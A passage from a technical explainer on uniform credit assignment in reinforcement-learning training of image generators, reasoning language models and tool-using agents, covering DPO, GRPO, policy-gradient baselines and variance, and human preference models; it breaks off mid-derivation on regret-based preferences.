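# Crediting every step with a verdict on the outcome: when it is justified in image generation, reasoning and agent training

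## What does it mean to give every step the verdict on the outcome?

Uniform credit is a way of training AI systems that reach a result through many steps. A person or an automatic test judges the finished result, and the training method applies that judgment to every step that led to it. Developers use it to train image generators, language models that reason in text before they answer, and agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Nobody has to inspect the individual steps, but the method will inevitably misjudge some of them, because an attempt can succeed despite bad steps or fail despite good ones.

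In image generation, for example, *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trains a model that turns random noise into a picture through 20 small updates. The model makes two pictures from the same prompt and the same starting noise. The pictures differ because the updates add fresh randomness. A person picks the better of the two finished pictures. Training then raises the probability of each of the 20 updates that produced the chosen picture and lowers the probability of each of the 20 that produced the other, on the assumption that every update in the preferred sequence was better than its counterpart.

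One human choice therefore yields 20 training comparisons. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, people compared pictures for 4,000 prompts in each round of training, which makes up to 80,000 comparisons of single updates per round. The researchers showed them only finished pictures because the states in between are noise or half-formed images, and people can't easily tell which of two such images will lead to the better picture.

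### Basic terms

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and steps that led to one result. A *state* is the situation at one point in that sequence, and a *step* is one decision made there, such as a denoising update, a line of reasoning or an agent's action. The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next step in a given state. A *rollout* is a recorded run of the model, which may begin at the start of the task or at an intermediate state that researchers choose.

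The *outcome verdict* is a score, a preference or a pass/fail on the final result alone. It can come from a person, a model of people's judgments, or a test. A *step label* is a judgment on one step itself, such as a teacher's mark against the fourth line of a proof. *Uniform credit* gives every step the outcome verdict in place of its own step label.

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". In one of the survey's toy examples, an agent chooses between two actions in every state, but the first choice alone determines whether it gets the reward. Uniform credit would also reward all the later choices,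 though none of them made any difference. *Misattributed credit* is reward for a step that did not help, as in this example, or blame for one that did no harm.

### Images, reasoning and agents

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* that a fixed procedure adds noise to real images little by little, and a neural network learns to reverse it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, each time getting a slightly cleaner image. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) treat this as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the current time and the current noisy image, and the step is the choice of the next, less noisy image. They split the process up because nobody can compute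 exactly how probable a whole picture is under a diffusion model, but each single update is a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so its probability is easy to compute and to change.

Flow models are closely related to diffusion models. They learn which direction to move a noisy image at each moment, and follow it in small steps until a picture appears. In the basic form, the starting noise determines the entire path. To train such a model by trial and error, researchers add randomness to the steps, so that each step has a probability that training can raise or lower.

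The verdict on an image often comes from a person, but it can also be computed. Black and colleagues used the file size of the compressed picture as one verdict. Another came from a program trained on 176,000 human ratings to predict how attractive people will find an image. For a third, a vision-language model described the picture, and the score measured how well the description matched the prompt. All three apply only to the finished picture. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) uses the same formulation, in which the reward is zero at every step until the final image exists.

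A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it may write a long chain of reasoning before answering a hard question. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the step as the next token. A human reader would more naturally treat a line or a stage of the argument as a step. Trajectories run from about 500 tokens on school-level arithmetic problems to 30,000 or more on competition mathematics.

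In this setting the judge is usually a short program. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the common form, in which the verdict is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike the half-formed image, the reasoning is plain text that a person could read, but the judge compares only the answers.

An agent works in turns. For example, it reads a bug report and asks to open a file, and the computer returns the file's contents. It then edits a line and runs the program, and the computer returns an error message. The environment returns an observation after each action, and the next action depends on that observation. Zhang counts the model's whole response in one turn as a step. The state includes the history and the condition of the environment, which the agent sees only in part. Trajectories commonly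 run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up for a software-repair benchmark, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

The verdict on an agent is typically whether it succeeded at the end, for instance whether the program it repaired passes a set of tests. Such tests check the final state of the environment. If the agent deleted a file at turn 10 and restored it at turn 40, that state may show no sign of either action.

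### Value, Q-function and advantage

Three quantities make the idea of a step's contribution precise. Write $R(\tau)$ for the outcome verdict on a trajectory $\tau$, expressed as a number. For a state $s$ and a step $a$,

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\mid s],\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\mid s,a],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The *value* $V(s)$ is the average verdict from state $s$ onward. The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the average verdict after taking step $a$ in that state. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better the step is than the policy's average step from the same state. All three assume that the current policy makes the remaining decisions, so they change as the model changes. A clever but difficult first move in a proof may have a high advantage for a strong model and a negative one for a weak model that cannot complete the proof from there.

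Suppose a model solves a problem in three lines, and the verdict is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before the first line, the model would succeed in half of its attempts, so the value is 0.5. The first line raises the value to 0.7. The second contains a mistake, and the value falls to 0.4. The third corrects the mistake and states the right answer, which brings the value to 1. The advantage of each line is the change in value, so the three advantages are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6.

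They add up to 0.5, which is the verdict minus the value at the start. The match is no accident. In text and in denoising, a step fully determines the next state, so $Q(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})$, and the intermediate values cancel in the sum:

$$\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)=R(\tau)-V(s_0).$$

The outcome gives the total, and credit assignment divides it among the steps. Uniform credit instead gives every line the full +0.5, including the line with the slip. With agents, the total also depends on chance events in the environment. If a web page fails to load, the value drops although no step was at fault, and the advantages no longer add up exactly to the verdict minus the starting value.

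### How a preference becomes an update

Much of the training that relies on uniform credit uses one of two rules. The first takes preferences between pairs and rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output $x$ for a prompt $c$ has a hidden score $r(c,x)$, and that the chance of a person preferring output $x^w$ to output $x^l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

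$$P(x^w \succ x^l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. The model therefore allows for people sometimes picking the worse output, but it doesn't represent the steps that produced either one.

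Developers can use the formula to train a separate reward model, which predicts the hidden scores, and then train the policy to earn high scores from it. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO. They start from the usual aim of earning a high score without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. For the policy that does best at this aim, the score of an output equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs no reward model:

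$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

Lowering this loss pushes the preferred output's probability up and the rejected output's down. The push is strongest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference, and Yang and colleagues set it to 0.1.

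In this loss $x$ stands for a whole output. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum over the steps, and the preference applies to the sum. A poor step can sit inside a good sum without contradiction. Yang and colleagues go further and write a separate loss for each step $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^w\mid s_i^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^w\mid s_i^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^l\mid s_i^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^l\mid s_i^l)}\right)\right].$$

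The stepwise loss makes 20 separate comparisons, one for each update, and favors the preferred trajectory in every one. The researchers chose it partly to save memory. They estimated that applying ordinary DPO to a complete denoising trajectory would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the stepwise loss can process one update at a time.

### How a score becomes an update

The second rule works with numerical scores. It is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of $G$ answers, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments, and each answer $i$ receives a score $R_i$. The rule subtracts the group's mean from that score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token $t$ of the answer:

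$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive $\hat{A}$ and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits that keep each update small. DeepSeek scored answers with a trained reward model, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 32 of 64 answers are right, every token of a right answer gets +1 and every token of a wrong answer gets −1. If only 4 are right, the tokens of right answers get about +3.9 and those of wrong answers about −0.26. If all 64 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, since every score equals the mean.

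Calling $\hat{A}$ an advantage can be misleading, because the group's mean estimates the value of the starting point, $V(s_0)$, and not the value of the state just before token 300. So $\hat{A}$ is an estimate of the total from the three-line example, rescaled and copied to every token, and it doesn't vary with the index $t$ in the formula.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate, disputed choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, where the answers hardly vary in correctness. A proposal from 2025 drops the division, which reduces the weight on hard questions with a few right answers among many wrong ones. Those may be the questions a model can learn the most from. The original rule also averages over the tokens of each answer, so although all tokens within an answer get the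 same credit, a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token answer with the same score.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which tokens in the same trajectory can receive different credit. A *process reward model*, trained to score single steps, rates each reasoning step, and each token receives the sum of the normalized ratings from its own step onward. An *outcome reward model* scores only whole trajectories.

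### Every move of a won game

Game-playing programs copied a verdict to every step before image generators and language models did. Yang and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing to these programs, which give each move of a won game a reward of +1 and each move of a lost game −1. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned partly this way. It played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training made every move it had played more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. Players who lose still make good moves, so the method relied on a great many games to distinguish good moves from bad ones.

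AlphaGo also had a second network, which estimated who would win from a given board position. Copying a game's result to all its positions caused trouble here, because successive positions look almost alike and the network memorized games instead of learning to judge positions. Its designers avoided this by taking only one position from each of 30 million separate games. Two hundred positions from one game share a single verdict, so they hold much less information than two hundred positions from separate games. The same caution applies to the 80,000 comparisons of denoising updates, which rest on at most 4,000 human choices. Yang and colleagues describe their stepwise loss as multiplying the use of each pair by the number of steps, which is true of the training examples, but it doesn't add any human judgments.

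### A signal to average or a claim about a step

A copied verdict can serve two purposes, and people who discuss the practice do not always keep them apart.

One use of the verdict is to supply a noisy signal for averaging. A +1 on a bad move in a won game is an error, but training doesn't rely on any single label being correct. It only requires that, over many trajectories, helpful moves appear in wins more often than harmful ones, so that the errors tend to cancel.

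The other purpose is to judge the step itself, for example to say that a move was good, a line of reasoning was sound, or an action caused the failure. A developer makes such a claim when she cuts single lines out of successful solutions and keeps them as examples of correct reasoning, or when she tells a customer which of an agent's actions went wrong because the task failed. Averaging can't correct a mistake in a claim like this. One way to tell the two purposes apart is to imagine throwing away all the trajectories but one. The signal would become nearly useless, but the claim would still hold if it was justified.

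The training rule alone does not always show which purpose the verdict serves. GRPO samples 64 answers to a question, which looks like averaging. Yet long answers almost never repeat each other word for word, so most states occur only once, and the averaging has to happen inside the network, which tends to respond alike to similar states. Yang and colleagues word their assumption as a claim about every update in a single pair of images. But they train on thousands of pairs, and the training might succeed even if the claim is false for a large share of the updates. Showing that many individual updates got the wrong label would therefore refute the assumption without establishing that the training fails.

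Whether uniform credit is justified therefore depends on what it is used for. If it is averaged into a signal, we need to know under what conditions the errors cancel and how many trajectories that takes. When it is used to make a claim about a step, the question is whether a verdict on the outcome can ever be enough evidence, or whether someone has to examine the step.

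## Why can learning succeed when every step gets the same credit?

Uniform credit can work because it follows mathematically from the goal of raising the average verdict. The rule derived from that goal multiplies each step's contribution to the model's update by the same outcome verdict. The derivation does not depend on whether any single step was good.

### The policy gradient

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $J(\theta)$ for the average verdict over the trajectories that the model produces:

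$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ is the change in the parameters that raises this average fastest. The parameters affect how probable each trajectory is, but they don't affect the verdict on a given trajectory. Since $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau).$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product. It multiplies the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each step and the environment's probability for each response. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. What remains is the policy gradient in its simplest form:

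$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one step more probable, and the same verdict multiplies them all. In practice, training estimates the average from a batch of sampled trajectories. Ronald Williams published this method as REINFORCE in 1992, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the core of GRPO from it. A practical advantage, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the verdict can come from a simulator or any other source that has no usable formula, because the gradient passes through the policy's probabilities and not through the verdict.

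### Right on average, wrong in single cases

Trajectories that take step $a$ in state $s$ get different verdicts because different things happen afterwards, and the average of those verdicts is, by definition, $Q(s,a)$. At this step, all of these trajectories push the parameters in the same direction, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, so their verdicts affect the total push only through their average. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to an online course, proves this by splitting each trajectory into the part up to the step and the part after it. Fixing the earlier part also fixes the direction, and averaging over the later part turns the verdict into the Q-function. A copied verdict is therefore one noisy measurement of $Q(s,a)$.

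Developers usually subtract a *baseline* $b(s)$ from the verdict. It can be any number that depends on the state but not on the step chosen there. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all the possible steps add up to 1, so an equal push on every alternative moves nothing. With the value $V(s)$ as the baseline, the average credit for a step becomes its advantage:

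$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

GRPO instead subtracts an estimate of $V(s_0)$ at every step. In the earlier three-line solution, $V(s_0)$ was 0.5, and the slip in the second line lowered the value from 0.7 to 0.4. Over many runs, the slip earns an average credit of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, while the average second line written from the same state earns 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. The difference between them is −0.3, which equals the slip's advantage, even though the baseline was 0.5 and not that state's value of 0.7.

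The gap between $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_0)$ distorts the credit for a single step. But the gap depends only on the state, so by the baseline proof in Mishra and colleagues' paper, it disappears from the average gradient and adds only noise. The same paper nevertheless describes it as a bias that makes GRPO unsuitable for tasks with many turns. The group's mean also includes each trajectory's own verdict. Without the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average gradient by a factor of $1-1/G$ without changing its direction. With 64 answers, the reduction is under 2%.

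The same logic appears in the arithmetic of one group. Suppose that some of the $n$ runs in a group share an event, such as checking a result twice. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) proves that the total GRPO credit of those runs is

$$\sum_{i:\,H_i=1}\hat A_i=\frac{n\,p_H(1-p_H)\,\Delta}{\sigma},$$

where $p_H$ is the share of runs with the event, $\Delta$ is their success rate minus that of the other runs, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If four of eight runs include the double check and three of them succeed, while only one of the other four does, the total is +2. One failed run with a double check still received blame, but the three successes outweighed it. The formula measures an association within one small group, however, and an event that merely happened to accompany success would earn the same credit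 there.

### Five steps, twenty steps and repaired mistakes

Suppose a task takes five steps, each step independently has a 0.8 probability of being good, and a run succeeds only if all five are good. The success rate is $0.8^5=0.328$. A failed run contains about 1.5 mistakes on average, so about 70% of the steps in failed runs were good, but uniform credit penalizes them as much as the mistakes.

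The baseline is now the success rate, 0.328. When a given step is good, the run succeeds if the other four are good too, which happens with probability $0.8^4=0.410$. A good step's average credit is therefore 0.410 − 0.328 = +0.082. A run with a bad step never succeeds, so a bad step's average credit is −0.328. Training therefore raises the probability of good steps and lowers that of bad ones, even though most of the steps that get negative credit are good.

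With 20 steps, each good with probability 0.95, the success rate is similar, but about 92% of the steps in failed runs are good. Long reasoning resembles this case. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first error in failed solutions to math problems, and more than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step. Outcome credit would penalize the long stretch of sound steps before each of these late errors.

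Mistakes can also earn credit if they are repaired later in the run. If half of all mistakes in the five-step task are repaired, a step ruins the run with probability 0.1, and the success rate rises to $0.9^5=0.590$. Each step is good with probability 0.8 and a repaired mistake with probability 0.1, so one in nine steps in successful runs is a mistake that gets credit.

| Task | Success rate | Good steps in failed runs | Mistakes in successful runs | Average credit of a good step | Average credit of a mistake |
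|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, no repairs | 0.328 | 70% | none | +0.082 | −0.328 |
| 20 steps, no repairs | 0.358 | 92% | none | +0.019 | −0.358 |
| 5 steps, half of mistakes repaired | 0.590 | 67% | 11% | +0.066 | −0.262 |

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy objected that a model may take several wrong turns before it finds the answer, and that training then reinforces every one of them. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". His description of a single run is accurate, but in the example a mistake ends up in a failed run about twice as often as in a successful one, so its average credit is still negative. Karpathy calls the problem noise, and he is right that each verdict takes a lot of computation. Even averaged over many runs, the verdict doesn't discourage a detour that wastes time without changing the chance of a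 right answer, because such a detour has an advantage of zero.

### How noise grows with length

In text and denoising, where the advantages of the steps add up to the verdict minus the starting value, the credit for step $t$ splits into three parts:

$$R(\tau)-V(s_0)=\underbrace{V(s_t)-V(s_0)}_{\text{earlier steps}}+\underbrace{A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{this step}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k>t}A(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{later steps}}.$$

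Only the middle part concerns the step itself. The effects of the other parts cancel out over many trajectories, but in a single long trajectory they can be far larger than the step's own effect. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar split and treats everything except a token's own contribution as noise.

Length adds noise in another way, because the update sums one direction per step. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this sum to a random walk, whose variance increases with every step. The paper links this noise to training collapse, in which a model improves for hundreds of updates and then suddenly gets much worse.

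There is some disagreement about how fast the noise grows. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) states that the variance of the outcomes that follow a single action can grow exponentially with the length of the task. That can't happen with a pass/fail verdict, because the variance of a number between 0 and 1 never exceeds 0.25. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for such verdicts, the variance of the gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the average squared size of each step's gradient stays below a fixed limit.

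Wei and colleagues also measured how the noise scale grows with task length in two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot. The noise scale is roughly the number of trajectories a batch needs for signal and noise to be equally large. When they made the task 40 times longer, from 5 steps to 200, GRPO's noise scale grew by a factor of about 41 for the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and about 28 for the robot (from 144 to 4,032).

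### What reduces the noise

The simplest remedy is to sample more trajectories, since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to their number. There is separate theory on how many verdicts are needed to tell good steps from bad ones.

Comparing runs from a shared starting point also helps. All the answers in a GRPO group respond to the same question, so its difficulty cancels out when they are compared. Restarting several runs from the same intermediate state likewise cancels out the luck of the earlier steps.

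Better baselines reduce noise without extra runs. With only one run per question, a developer can use the average verdict on earlier runs as the baseline. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) proves that this leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the baseline was fixed before the new run began. Every token in the run still gets the same credit. According to *SocialRL* (2026), which analyzes training on dialogues, using a single baseline per prompt instead of one that depends on the current state can add variance with each turn.

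Li and colleagues adjust the baseline at every token position without training another network. They average the group's verdicts, giving more weight to answers that have contained more uncertain choices so far, because those answers add the most noise. With this baseline, groups of 4 answers performed as well as groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens.

A *critic* is a second network that estimates the value of each intermediate state. With it, training can subtract $V(s_t)$ instead of $V(s_0)$ and replace some of the randomness of later steps with predicted values. But those predictions contain errors that a larger batch doesn't remove. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that uses a critic. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points when each update used 4 or 16 trajectories. With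 1,024 or more, GRPO equalled or beat every version of PPO. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 trajectories, and the methods tied at 2,048.

This is consistent with uniform credit being noisy but right on average. It needs more data, and with enough data its disadvantage largely disappears. But the extra data can take a lot of compute. One version of PPO with 128 terminal trajectories per update matched GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU hours compared with GRPO's 342. In the 200-step robot task, two of the three PPO versions still led at the largest batch tested, 65,536 trajectories.

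### When the errors stop cancelling

The cancellation requires that the current policy produced the trajectories and tried different steps from comparable states. The update must also be linear in the verdict, so that the update for an average verdict equals the average of the updates.

The Q-function depends on which policy finishes the task, so when a fixed dataset contains a stronger model's runs, their verdicts can credit moves that the model in training could not follow up. In principle, developers can correct for old data by reweighting each step. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the exact weight is found by dividing each token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplying these ratios for all tokens so far. This product is extremely unstable. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable, the product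 is about 21,000. GRPO uses only the current token's ratio, which is much more stable but ignores any change in the model's chance of reaching that state.

When GRPO makes several updates from one batch, it uses clipping to limit how far each token's probability can move. Once a token's probability has risen past the limit, commonly about 20%, successful runs no longer push it up, but failed runs still push it down. If a helpful step appears in six successful runs and four failed ones, only the four failures then affect it, until its probability drops back below the limit. Clipping keeps the policy close to the one that produced the batch, but credit and blame no longer balance as the derivation requires. Clipping has no effect if training makes one update per batch and then samples again.

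If the policy always takes the same step in a given state, the verdicts give no evidence about whether another step would have been better. The same problem arises when every attempt fails. On a set of olympiad-level problems, Yang, Bai and colleagues found no successful answer in more than 80% of groups at the start of training. The states must also be comparable. If one run makes a good move from a hopeless position and another makes a poor move from a winning one, their verdicts mostly reflect the positions. Correcting for this takes a large sample of runs, not just a single pair.

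**Training only on successes.** Discarding failed runs need not break the averaging. If the verdict is 1 or 0, failed runs contribute nothing to the simplest policy gradient, so one update on fresh successes still uses a valid, though noisy, estimate of that gradient. Reusing those successes causes the problem. Yang, Bai and colleagues write ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions as the same update applied to a fixed dataset. In the example with repaired mistakes, a model trained to copy its first successful runs lowers its rate of mistakes from one in five to one in nine, then stops improving because it has matched the rate in the data. If it samples new runs and again trains only on the successes, the rate falls to one in 17, and another round lowers it to one in 33.

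With graded scores, keeping only the best runs can also favor the wrong step. Suppose a safe step always leads to a score of 0.6, and a gamble leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. The safe step is better on average, but a developer who trains only on runs that score above 0.8 will reinforce only the gamble, because the cutoff makes the update a non-linear function of the verdict.

**Preference losses applied step by step.** The stepwise loss that Yang, Tao and colleagues used for image generation has the gradient

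$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_i=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-z_i)\big(\nabla\log\pi(a_i^w\mid s_i^w)-\nabla\log\pi(a_i^l\mid s_i^l)\big)\Big],$$

where $z_i$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio margin, meaning the amount by which training has so far favored the preferred step over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. At the start of training every $z_i$ is zero and every step has the same weight, $\beta/2$. The first update is therefore ordinary uniform credit, with +1 for the chosen picture and −1 for the other. After that, each step's weight depends on how far training has already moved that step, so opposite verdicts no longer cancel in proportion to their frequency.

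Using one preference 20 times also changes where training stops. Suppose people would prefer one of two pictures 60% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Ordinary DPO reaches its minimum for this pair when the margins of the 20 updates add up to about 4.1. The stepwise loss reaches its minimum when each update has a margin of about 4.1, or about 81 in total, which moves the model much further from the reference. The two denoising paths also share a state only at the beginning, so nearly all later comparisons are between steps from different states.

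Breaking these conditions removes the guarantee, but it doesn't always prevent learning. In the language-model experiments by Wei and colleagues, terminal agents trained on data from policies up to four versions old. The training also ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much and divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives questions different weights. GRPO still caught up with the critics as batches grew, as it mostly did in the control tasks that met the conditions.

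### The step rewards hidden in GRPO

When several answers to a question begin with the same words, GRPO can compare their outcomes to learn something specific about that beginning. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to a method that rewards individual steps, using Monte Carlo estimates (averages over random samples) as the step rewards.

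In their example, a model gives six answers, which score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. The answers that score 1, 0 and 0 begin with the same three tokens. GRPO gives each of these answers its own credit, but at the shared tokens all three push the parameters in the same direction, so only the sum of their credits matters. For a set $\lambda$ of answers with a shared beginning in a group $\mathbb{G}$, that sum is

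$$\sum_{i\in\lambda}\hat A_i=|\lambda|\cdot\frac{\operatorname{mean}(R\text{ in }\lambda)-\operatorname{mean}(R\text{ in }\mathbb{G})}{\operatorname{std}(R\text{ in }\mathbb{G})}.$$

The update would be the same if the shared tokens in every answer received the set's average credit. In effect, these tokens receive a reward of 0.33, the average score of the answers that continue from them, while the tokens after them receive their own answer's score. The argument about averaging over trajectories therefore also applies within a single group. The 0.33 is a rough estimate, from three samples, of how well the model does after that beginning.

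The proof assumes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and a loss that weights all tokens in the group equally. It holds for any group, but it matters in practice only if some answers share a beginning. Sullivan and Koller looked for shared beginnings while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found them in 99.8% of 6,700 groups of six answers and in all 1,100 groups of 36, though a shared first token is enough to count. The proportion of text inside shared beginnings rose sharply as training went on and the answers grew more alike. But once an answer has diverged from all the others, the rest of it gets uniform credit.

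Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in GRPO. In the example, the shared beginning scores 0.33 on average, below the group's mean of 0.42, so GRPO lowers its probability, even though the best answer starts that way. The factor $|\lambda|$ triples the size of this update because three answers share the beginning. GRPO also strongly reinforces a common beginning with good results, which discourages the model from exploring others. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it.

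Whether this is an error in GRPO is debatable. The policy gradient weights a step by how often the policy takes it, so a beginning that appears three times should count three times. Lowering its probability is also correct if its true average verdict is below the mean, although three samples are weak evidence of that. λ-GRPO is better understood as deliberately departing from the plain gradient to protect rare beginnings.

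Sullivan and Koller compared λ-GRPO with GRPO on two small models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, each with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model. λ-GRPO scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many training steps on average. Only two of the 20 differences exceed twice their standard error, and both come from the Qwen model without the penalty. That model's average score was 51.8% before this training, 48.4% after GRPO and 55.8% after λ-GRPO, so almost half of the gap between the two methods comes from GRPO making the model worse.

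## What does a human judgment of the whole say about its parts?

When a person chooses between two attempts at a task, the choice doesn't record which part of either attempt made the difference. To derive rewards for single steps from such choices, researchers have to assume something about how people weigh the parts. Different assumptions can fit the same choices but credit different steps.

### Adding up the moments of a clip

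Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games from people's comparisons of short video clips. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each. They typically took three to five seconds to pick one, call them equal or decline to compare them. A neural network $\hat r$ then learned to assign a reward to each moment, on the assumption that the choice depends on the totals:

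$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t\hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)-\sum_t\hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)\Big).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observed at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a sum as the hidden score.

The formula assumes that the judge adds up the moments in a clip and gives each the same weight, so a clip with a good first half and a bad second half scores the same as one with the halves swapped. Christiano and colleagues note that their formula can be read as assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip. The formula also ignores what happens before or after the clip, so a robot about to fall loses no score until it falls.

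A single choice shows only that one total is probably higher than the other, and a total can be divided among the moments in endless ways. The network learns the rewards for single moments from many comparisons in which similar moments appear alongside different ones. If clips that contain a stumble keep losing, whatever else happens in them, the network learns a low reward for stumbling. The same kind of averaging makes uniform credit work, but here it happens in the reward model. The drawback is similar too, since longer clips gave the researchers more information per clip but less per frame. Single frames were still less efficient overall, because people needed time just to understand the situation.

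One of the Atari results suggests that people judge where a clip is heading as well as what happens in it, rather than simply adding up what they see. In the racing game Enduro, an agent has to pass other cars, which it rarely manages by random exploration. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed the same kind of agent trained on the game's own score.

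### Judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior. Write $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ for the value, Q-function and advantage when the best possible policy, and not the current one, makes the remaining decisions. Because this setting has a reward $r_t$ at each step, $V^*(s)$ is the total reward still to come. The *regret* of a clip is

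$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

and the chance of a person preferring clip 1 is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1).$$

The best available step adds no regret, and any worse step adds some. If each step fully determines the next state, the intermediate values cancel:

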